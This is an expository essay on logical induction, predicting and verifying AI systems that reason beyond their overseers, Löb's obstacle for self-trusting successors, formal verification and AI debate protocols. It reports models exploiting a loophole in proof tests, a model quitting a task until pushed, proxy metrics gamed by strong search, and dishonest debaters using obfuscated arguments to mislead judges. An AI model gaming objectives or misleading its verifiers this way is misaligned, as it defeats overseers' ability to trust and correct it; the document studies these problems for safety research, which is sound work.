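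A reasoner could achieve this simply by giving every statement a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appeared. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a feasible method produces one statement a day, and all of them are theorems. The probability that the inductor gives each day's statement on that day approaches 1, even if the proofs are so long that the deductive process falls ever further behind. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas after verifying enough of them, although Ramanujan often gave no proof.

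The same applies to predicting what programs print. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. A logical inductor comes to expect that each new input will produce one of these three outputs, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. Its prices for the three outputs come to total about $1, although it may be unable to predict which one is right.

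If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor doesn't become certain of everything that is true. For example, Gödel showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. A logical inductor using those axioms comes to believe that no proof of any given length will produce a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

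Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should approach certainty about a general statement as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives further results on the limits of computable inductive logics. So even the trillions of zeros that computers had found would not have guaranteed a price near $1 for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code shows that the hypothesis has a proof, so its price would eventually approach $1, provided the deductive process uses strong enough axioms.

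Logical inductors also come to trust their own later beliefs. If the reasoner expected a price to rise next month, a trader could buy now and sell then, so today's price has to approach today's estimate of the later one. Similarly, suppose we ask a logical inductor how likely a statement is, assuming that it will later give the statement a probability above 95%. Once it has learned how its beliefs change, it will answer about 95% or more, even if the statement seems unlikely to it now. Paradoxes are an exception, such as the statement "The price of this statement next month will be below 50 cents", which a later price of 60 cents would show to be false. Trusting a different and more capable reasoner raises further problems.

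### What it does not guarantee

All these guarantees concern the long run, and none ensures a good price for a particular statement by a particular date. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its price for "1 + 1 = 2" could be zero for the first million days.

Nobody can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could take any statement and any price below $1 and name a day after which the statement, if provable, would stay above that price. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price was too low for a provable statement. One of them would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement approaches a limit below $1. But no program can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is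 provable, so the program we supposed cannot exist.

The long-run record can also look bad for a very long time. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the statements in a block are true if a certain distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The right price for each statement is 50 cents. But after a block of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements the reasoner priced at 50 cents will have been true.

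The algorithm is also far too slow to run. Each trader is feasible to run, but the market has to simulate more and more of them and find suitable prices by brute force. It tests each list of prices against every way of making the relevant statements true or false, and each extra statement doubles the number of ways. Limiting traders to n² steps, for instance, would make the market faster but cause it to miss more patterns. The algorithm also does not choose which statements to think about, which is one of the main things a reasoner with limited time has to do.

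Garrabrant and colleagues accept all this. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting sequences, which no computer can carry out. The basic idea of Solomonoff's method, combining many predictors and giving more weight to simple and accurate ones, is now common in statistics and machine learning.

### Work since 2024

No published version of the criterion appears to guarantee good prices by a given date. Researchers have made some progress on related problems. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) describes an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff's method that works for sequences that randomised programs can generate efficiently. The result depends on an assumption about time-bounded computation, and it concerns predicting the next symbol in a sequence, not judging whether an unproved statement is true.

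Other researchers want rules that hold at every stage and not just in the long run. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies procedures that estimate the value of a mathematical expression from arguments that may fall short of proof. Suppose an estimator puts a quantity at 90.5 based on one argument and is about to receive another. Its prediction of its next estimate should also be 90.5. If it predicted 95, its current estimate should already be 95. Logical inductors follow a similar rule approximately and eventually, but here the rule has to hold exactly, for every expression and every set of arguments. The paper also proposes, roughly, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

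A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) sets out similar rules for estimating the outputs of networks of logic gates. According to the chapter, there is no fundamental obstacle to extending them to computer programs in general. The chapter also discusses whether such estimates should really behave like averages in probability theory. Rules like these describe what a good estimator should do, which is easier than describing one that does it.

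Some statements are hard to bet on because no finite check can settle them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives an example where looking only at numbers up to some limit gives the wrong answer, however high the limit. The statement "Some whole number is at least as large as every whole number" is true if we consider only numbers up to 100, because 100 is such a number, and the same holds for any other limit. But the statement is false of the whole numbers, because there is no largest one.

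Logical induction is still a standard reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses programs that decide whether to cooperate after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If it runs out of time before finding a proof, it has no way to use whatever evidence it found during the search. While the search was still running, a logical inductor would supply a probability that the other program will cooperate. But the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that this probability will be accurate by the time FairBot has to decide.

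## Predicting a system that reasons further than its overseer

Like FairBot, an overseer often has to decide by a deadline. The system she oversees may also work out consequences much faster than she can. She could know its goal, its instructions and everything it has read, and still not know what it will do.

### The argument from unseen consequences

The link between deduction and alignment is an argument that goes roughly as follows:

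1. An overseer may know a system's goal, its instructions and the information it has.
2. Together these entail which actions would serve the goal best, but the overseer does not thereby know which actions those are.
3. The system can work out more of these consequences than the overseer can.
4. So the system may act in ways she did not foresee, even if it gets no new data.

The first premise credits the overseer with more knowledge than she would have in practice. Developers write a language model's instructions, but its goals, if it has any, come from training, and nobody can simply read them off its weights. Rejecting the premise for this reason makes the overseer's position worse, because she then knows even less about the system.

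The second premise needs some care because a system's goal alone does not determine what it will do. Several actions may serve the goal equally well, and a system with limited time may miss the best one. A full description of the program and its inputs does entail what the system will do, but an overseer who has that description may be unable to work through the deduction.

### HAWK

Experts can miss a serious weakness in a public design, as they did with the cryptographic scheme HAWK. HAWK produces digital signatures, which let a computer check where a message came from. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for new signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and HAWK reached the third round after two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's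 key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. An automorphism is a way of moving a lattice exactly onto itself, such as turning a grid of squares by 90 degrees. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism could use it to attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether one could be found efficiently for HAWK's lattice. Claude found one. The published design already entailed that this was possible, but cryptographers had not known it.

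Recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Its expected running time is about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores (The Hacker News, 2026). Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

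Claude read published papers and ran calculations, but it made no new observations of the outside world. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science, was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Even someone watching the work closely might have guessed the outcome wrong, because one of the two copies of Claude that looked into the key idea rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work.

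HAWK is strong evidence for the second and third premises. The system produced the attack the researcher asked for, so HAWK isn't an example of a system doing something its overseer didn't want.

### Meeting an objective in an unexpected way

Another Anthropic researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version it worked on scrambles a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full version has. One stage of the best earlier attack on seven rounds had to try 256 values. Claude invented a calculation, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that gives the same result for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The calculation is slower than the one it replaces, but with other improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster. The new attack is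 still far too slow to use, and it does not affect the full cipher.

The researcher typed the objective and so knew it exactly, but could not have predicted the Möbius Bridge. Knowing the objective also would not have been enough to predict that Claude would give up at the start. Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and later tried to switch to a different one. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. Once Claude had an attack, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

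In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's 2026 PROOFGRID tests, OpenAI's models surprised the researchers by trying to cite all the premises at once and jump straight to the conclusion. The premises did entail the conclusion, so such a step met the stated requirement, but it didn't prove anything in the sense the researchers wanted. The loophole followed from the researchers' own rules, and the models needed no outside information to find it.

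The argument's conclusion is only that the system may surprise its overseer, and an unforeseen action is not necessarily harmful. How badly she can be surprised depends partly on what the system can affect. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts noughts and crosses, where a person can list every possibility, with "rich" problems, where more computing keeps turning up better options. In the richest cases, people might not recognise a solution even if they saw it, much as an eleventh-century reader could not have understood the plans for an air conditioner.

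### Alice and Bob

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to imagine minds greater than our own. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play chess as well as it did. Its programmers could not predict each move, but they had good reason to expect it to play to win because they understood how it searched for moves.

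Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes "Vingean agency", which depends on this sort of ignorance. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. She may not share his goals, but he expects her to pursue her own at least as effectively as he could with the best plan he can think of. He can't predict what she will do, so he can only narrow down his expectations by asking what would be good or bad for her goals.

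To explain what Alice does, Bob needs to know her goals but has little use for a separate account of her beliefs. He doesn't think she is wrong about anything, so his best estimate of her beliefs is his own beliefs. Suppose she wants some cheese, and Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that it is on the left. If she knows where it is, Bob sees a 70% chance that she is certain it is on the left and a 30% chance that she is certain it is not. His expected value for her confidence in "left" is therefore 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%, the same as his own. When she turns left, he concludes that the cheese is there. Logical inductors defer to their own later beliefs in a similar way.

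If Bob could work out everything Alice would do, he would no longer need to think about her goals, and she would no longer have Vingean agency for Bob. Demski says ants have very little of it for him because he knows how they find the food in his house, though it is often easier just to assume they will find it. An observer who knew all the facts about Alice and saw all their consequences would find no Vingean agency in her. Demski thinks decision theory tends to take this observer's point of view, and so may leave out part of what an agent is.

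One reader did not see why it matters that the notion disappears. The reader argued that density helps us predict that a helium balloon will rise, even though someone who could follow every molecule would not need the idea. Demski replied that he was worried about a gap in the theory. Physicists can't make sense of entropy without considering what an observer is uncertain about, and he suspects the same is true of agency. By the reader's argument, the notion is still useful to overseers, because they will never be able to follow every step of a large model's computation.

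Other readers doubted that Bob can do without a model of Alice's beliefs. If she has just invented general relativity, he may know that she believes time and space are relative but have no idea what this means, and he will have to keep using Newton's physics for his predictions. Demski answered that Bob can accept the statement too, even if he can't use it, but conceded that if Alice started writing mathematics that Bob could not even read as statements, Bob might need a special model of that behaviour.

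Bob may also have evidence that Alice lacks. However good a system is at deduction, it can't deduce the contents of a filing cabinet it has no information about. Today's AI systems know more than their overseers about some things and less about others, so they only partly fit Demski's description. In the AES project, the researcher's plan to keep looking for new ideas was better than Claude's plan to give up. An overseer who assumed that Claude's plan would always be at least as good as her own best plan would have stopped too early.

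### When the goal is uncertain

Bob's predictions depend almost entirely on what he knows about Alice's goal. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that she wants bread instead of cheese, and he knows that the bread is on the left. The probability that she turns left is now 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1, or 85%. If she does, the probability that the cheese is on the left is 0.7/0.85, or about 82%, whereas he would have been certain if he had known that she wanted cheese. He also can't predict that she will end up with cheese. If he is wrong about her goal, her ability makes his predictions less accurate, because she is more likely to get what she actually wants.

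Overseers can make this kind of mistake even when they write the goal themselves. They often have to give a system a measure of success that matches what they want in most cases but not all. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that such a measure can work under a weak search and fail under a strong one. Suppose one plan in 100,000 gets an excellent score by a route that nobody wants. A system that tries ten plans at random has about a 0.01% chance of finding one, so tests on it would probably not reveal the problem. A system that tries a million will almost certainly find one and, if the score is high enough, choose it.

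One partial remedy is to have the system search less hard. It could start with a range of actions that people trust on the whole, rank them by the measure, and choose at random from the top 1%. If the measure overrates the trusted actions by an average of c, it overrates the top fraction f by an average of at most c/f, or 100 times c for the top 1%, since at worst all the error falls within that fraction. An overseer can therefore limit the expected damage without predicting any particular action. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that it isn't clear where the trusted range would come from, and that such a system has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or builds a successor.

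### Accepting a successor's proofs

A system that builds a more capable successor, like a human overseer, has to decide whether to approve the successor without knowing everything it will do. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. People reason this way whenever they rely on their future selves. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city may plan her route but not each turn of the steering wheel. A logically omniscient planner could not have this problem, because if she knew that her later actions would be rational, she would know exactly what they were.

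*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a system with a fallback action that people consider safe, such as doing nothing. A component that nobody has to trust can suggest another action, along with a formal proof that its expected result is at least as good as the fallback's. The system takes the suggested action only if it finds no mistake in the proof, and otherwise uses the fallback. If everything the system can prove is true, it never does worse on average than the fallback.

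Now suppose the suggestion is to hand over to a successor that works in the same way. The system can't list the successor's actions, but it can try to reason about them in general. In any situation, the successor will either use its own fallback or take an action it has proved to be at least as good, so its choices will always be at least as good as the fallback. This argument, which the designers would also use to defend the original system, assumes that whatever the successor proves is true.

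*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simpler case. A machine is allowed to perform some action only once it has established a statement A, so it builds an assistant to look for a proof. The assistant uses the same axioms and rules, and reports that it has proved A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed.

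### Löb's theorem

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Using a method of Gödel's, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".
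2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "if T proves S, then P", because that is equivalent to S. And T proves "T proves S", because it can check the proof. Together these give P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. We are assuming that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. But that is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
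5. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves S". By step 3, it proves P.

Fallenstein and Soares's system could follow a simple policy of accepting whatever its successor proves. To justify this policy within T, the system must prove "if T proves P, then P" for every P that the successor might prove. By Löb's theorem, T would then already prove every such P. If the policy covers all statements, T proves that 0 = 1. If it covers only claims that an action is at least as good as the fallback, T proves this about every action, including terrible ones. A proof system like T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) also points out.

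Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described this difficulty, now called the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. It also affects epistemic logic, where a person typically knows only truths and knows what she knows. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if people can form sentences like S about their own knowledge.

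The obstacle also protects the system from a bad argument. Suppose a system's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, and it can press the button now or leave itself unchanged and decide again later. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A system that can't trust its later self's proofs avoids the paradox and presses the button now.

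### Ways around the obstacle

An easy fix for Weaver's machine is for its programmers to tell it to act if it proves either A or "A is provable". The programmers have then decided to trust the proof system, and the machine doesn't have to justify their decision. But this fix is incomplete, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable", which should be enough for it to act, without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that each of infinitely many cases is provable and still be unable to conclude that all of them hold.

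*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects more generally that anyone who reasons with a logic must already believe, from outside it, that what it proves is true. On this view, the belief should extend to anyone else's proofs in the same logic, so trusting those proofs needs no further explanation. This describes well how mathematicians treat a proof that Lean has checked. They accept the theorem because they have reasons to trust Lean's rules and checkers, and Löb's theorem does not prevent this. The description fits less well for a successor that also relies on its own outside belief, because trust in a logic does not cover conclusions reached by adding an assumption to it.

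One way to deal with this is to give each system a stronger theory than its successor. T₀ consists of the usual axioms of set theory, T₁ adds the assumption that what T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A system that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but the seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify another in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares find this approach unsatisfactory.

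They are more hopeful about limiting the kind of statement that a system takes on trust. In one endless series of theories, each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems stating that a property holds at every time, where a program can check the property at any given time. "The system never destroys the world" might be such a claim, if a program could predict the world well enough to check it. A system could then approve replacements indefinitely without trusting everything they prove.

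Another approach is to replace proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch conditions under which a system that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. But one of their results comes close to assuming what it is meant to show, because the system's trust in its later choices depends on an assumption that it won't get stuck in a pattern where each choice looks best but the whole plan isn't. They admit this and try to replace the assumption with a more realistic one. Probabilistic systems can also fall into the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares cite an earlier one that does.

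Engineers can also judge each change separately instead of adopting a general policy of trust. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that may rewrite its own interpreter only if a separate checker accepts a proof that everything that worked before still works the same way. The system accepted a change that gives a meaning to expressions that previously had none, and rejected one that would have doubled every numerical answer. Such proofs are rarely available for changes to a large AI model. The makers of the *Darwin Godel Machine*, a program that rewrites its own code, thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are improvements. The program instead tests changes on programming problems, which shows only how they perform on those problems.

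Löb's theorem is therefore a narrower obstacle for human overseers than it may seem, because people do not reason entirely within one formal system and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular proof. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer study by Fallenstein and Soares, accepted that real AI systems were unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. The theorem does mean that a system can't establish by its own reasoning that its reasoning is always trustworthy. And even a perfect proof that an action is safe can't correct a false assumption about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the environment are for this reason no more reliable than statistical estimates. That goes too far, because a proof removes errors of reasoning.

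### Whether the word "knowledge" matters

Some people who worry about AI think it doesn't matter whether machines create knowledge. Arbital makes a similar point about intelligence. If a program is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, it is irrelevant whether anyone calls the program intelligent. In the same way, someone could use the attack on HAWK-256 to forge signatures whether or not Claude knew anything about lattices. One commentator adds that language models don't need to create knowledge alone, because developers can combine them with memory, planning and tools for experiments.

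This is right about the label, because the argument from unseen consequences does not depend on whether the system knows, believes or understands anything. It requires only that the system can find and use consequences the overseer has missed, so a philosopher who denies that machines have knowledge can accept every step.

But the debate about deduction still has practical consequences, because the containment argument can mislead people about what to guard against. If a system's results were contained in its inputs in a way that made them known, an overseer who had reviewed the inputs would have little left to worry about. She might try to prevent an attack on HAWK by removing every description of one from the training data, which would have achieved nothing in 2026 because nobody had written one. To decide what to withhold from a system, she needs an idea of what it could derive from the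 rest.

Disclosure matters as well as capability. Anthropic's researchers told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it, while a criminal with the same model might have kept it secret. The overseer also needs to distinguish a system that hasn't found an attack from one that has found it and not reported it, whether or not the unreported conclusion counts as knowledge. She can't do this from a list of the tasks the system has completed.

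## Checking conclusions one could not have found

An overseer who can't predict a system's conclusions may still be able to check them, just as someone who would struggle to factor 8051 can easily multiply 83 by 97. If every conclusion were like this, a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger system by rejecting anything that came without evidence she could check. Researchers have found ways to check many other kinds of conclusions, but most of these methods work only after the system has made a claim.

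### What a proof checker leaves to people

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), points out that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. They then need to understand only the checker, not the proof or the system that produced it. Lean experts relied on this when they accepted the Riemann proof. To prevent the proof from tampering with the check, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, where malicious code in the source files could not affect them.

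As with the Riemann proof, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. If the statement is about the world, they also have to judge whether its assumptions are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove that AI systems are safe, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. This approach needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The best evidence would be a formal proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure would also be acceptable.

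They argue that testing is not enough because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The approach suits some tasks very well. Suppose an AI system translates a program from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaws. The world model only has to describe the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. An overseer could accept such a translation from a system she didn't trust at all. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because somebody would have to define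 harm and predict what people will do with the advice.

Errors in the world model also add up over the steps of a plan. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe for ten steps in the model then has at least a 99% chance of being safe in reality. For a plan of 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37%.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software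 accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects over several years on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues meant narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee is far easier to prove, but it covers only the listed pathogens, and a system good at working out consequences may find one that isn't listed. Similarly, formally verifying an implementation of HAWK would not have protected it from Claude's attack, because the weakness was in the design.

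Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prove things about safety. This is less convincing, because a system can carry out a dangerous plan by modeling only one way to cause harm, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

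### Random questions

A proof checker reads every step of a proof. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a verifier can check a claim while reading much less if it can send the prover unpredictable questions. They called this exchange an interactive proof.

For a small example, take the statement "Ann or Bob is in the office", which is true in three of the four possible cases. Let *x* be 1 if Ann is in and 0 if she is away, and let *y* be the same for Bob. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so adding it up over the four cases gives the number of cases in which the statement is true. A prover can convince a verifier that the total is 3 without the verifier going through the cases:

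1. The prover adds up the formula for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, which is *x* + 1.
2. The verifier checks that *x* + 1 gives the right total. It is 1 when *x* is 0 and 2 when *x* is 1, and these add up to 3. The verifier then picks a random number for *x*, say 10, which makes *x* + 1 equal to 11.
3. The prover puts *x* = 10 into the original formula and sends the result, 10 − 9*y*.
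4. The verifier checks that this is consistent with the 11. It is 10 when *y* is 0 and 1 when *y* is 1, which add up to 11. The verifier then picks a random number for *y*, say 7, which makes 10 − 9*y* equal to −53.
5. The verifier puts both numbers into the original formula. Since 10 + 7 − 70 is also −53, it accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 4. It can't send *x* + 1, which adds up to 3, so it sends something false, such as 2*x* + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so they almost certainly differ at a random point. At *x* = 10, the false line gives 21 instead of 11. The prover now has to support the 21 with another false line, such as 10 + *y*. At *y* = 7 this gives 17, but the verifier calculates −53 from the original formula and rejects the claim. If the verifier picks its numbers at random from a million possibilities, it accepts a false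 claim at most about twice in a million attempts.

This saves no work with two people in the office. With 100 basic statements, though, the truth table has about 10³⁰ rows, while the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the original formula. The method is the same, except that the lines may become curves and the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if solving it would take exponential time.

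A limited verifier can check some deductions that may have no short proof. In propositional logic, a conclusion follows from its premises if no row of the truth table makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The prover only has to convince the verifier that the number of such rows is zero.

However, an honest prover may have to add up all 10³⁰ rows, which no AI system can do. Later protocols require much less work from the prover but cover fewer problems. The question also has to be as exact as a formula. The verifier learns that the claim is true but not why, and it can't easily convince others, because someone who reads a record of the exchange can't tell whether the prover knew the random numbers in advance. Only people who trust the verifier can rely on the record, whereas anyone can check a formal proof by rerunning Lean.

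### Debate between AI systems

Most questions people ask AI systems are less exact than a formula. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes checking informal arguments by having a second AI system attack them. A human judge decides which system won, and developers train both to win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system traces through the function, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to look up the version, without understanding the whole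 change.

This method narrows a dispute quickly. If the critic can repeatedly identify which half of the remaining argument contains a mistake, 30 rounds will reduce a billion steps to one. The 2018 paper proved that if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with a feasible amount of computing power can get the right answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory.

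But real debaters have limited computing power, and a critic may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. This is now called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after debaters in experiments had produced such arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which without factoring the number. The critic guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten more, and this continues until the judge looks at a tiny range that contains no factor and the dishonest debater wins.

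The trick would fail for 8051 because the critic could find the factor 83. It works when finding the mistake is infeasible. The overseer usually benefits when something is harder to find than to check, but here that difference helps the system that is trying to mislead her.

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of work. But the author in the software example would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up much of the efficiency of debate.

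### Estimating where the mistake is

The 2025 protocol keeps the narrowing but doesn't require anyone to find the mistake. It works roughly as follows:

1. One system, the prover, makes a claim, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that it is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim down into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and states whether the probability is too high or too low. It then breaks that subclaim down in the same way.
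4. In each round, the prover gains points if the new probabilities show that it was right about the direction of the error, and loses points if they show the opposite. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the new probabilities.

Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that one is false, so it rejects the original claim. To gain points, the prover has to find a subclaim for which 90% is too high or too low. If it picks one at random and states that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1 points each time. The tenth time it will lose 0.9 points, so its average gain is zero, and it can no longer gain points from a mistake that neither system can find.

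Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest prover can earn at least some minimum average score, however powerful the estimator is. They also prove that for every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average score close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right half the time can therefore earn only about half of what an honest prover is guaranteed. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims the prover breaks each claim into. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to keep q small.

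One assumption is that an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it uses. Another is that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only small doubts about the conclusion. Suppose we conclude that a drug works because eight of twelve studies, a majority, found that it does. If two of those eight, picked at random, are wrong, the majority is gone. Each of the eight had only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion was certain to fail, so the argument multiplies doubt by up to four. A 100-step proof multiplies it by up to 100, because one mistake at a random step ruins the proof, even though each step had only a 1% chance of being wrong.

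Long deductions are therefore the worst case for this protocol. Suppose each claim has eight subclaims and a debate lasts five rounds. If a critic challenged subclaims at random, developers would have to run roughly 8⁵, or 32,768, debates before one exposed a hidden mistake. The new protocol needs roughly 2⁵, or 32, if doubt about the argument only doubles in each round. But doubt grows eightfold in each round when a chain of deductions fails if any of the eight subclaims is false, so the advantage disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. This seems sensible, since formal proof is well suited to the long deductions that their protocol handles poorly.

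The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. An overseer would lose some true conclusions, which is better than accepting false ones. The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular question. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof constructs one using the right answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find it. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the six authors later found and corrected the mistake.

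### Experiments on debate

Most experiments have tested whether debate helps judges who lack information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer hard questions about a story they had not read. Human debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers and could quote short passages. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time.

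In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories. Human judges who followed the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76%.

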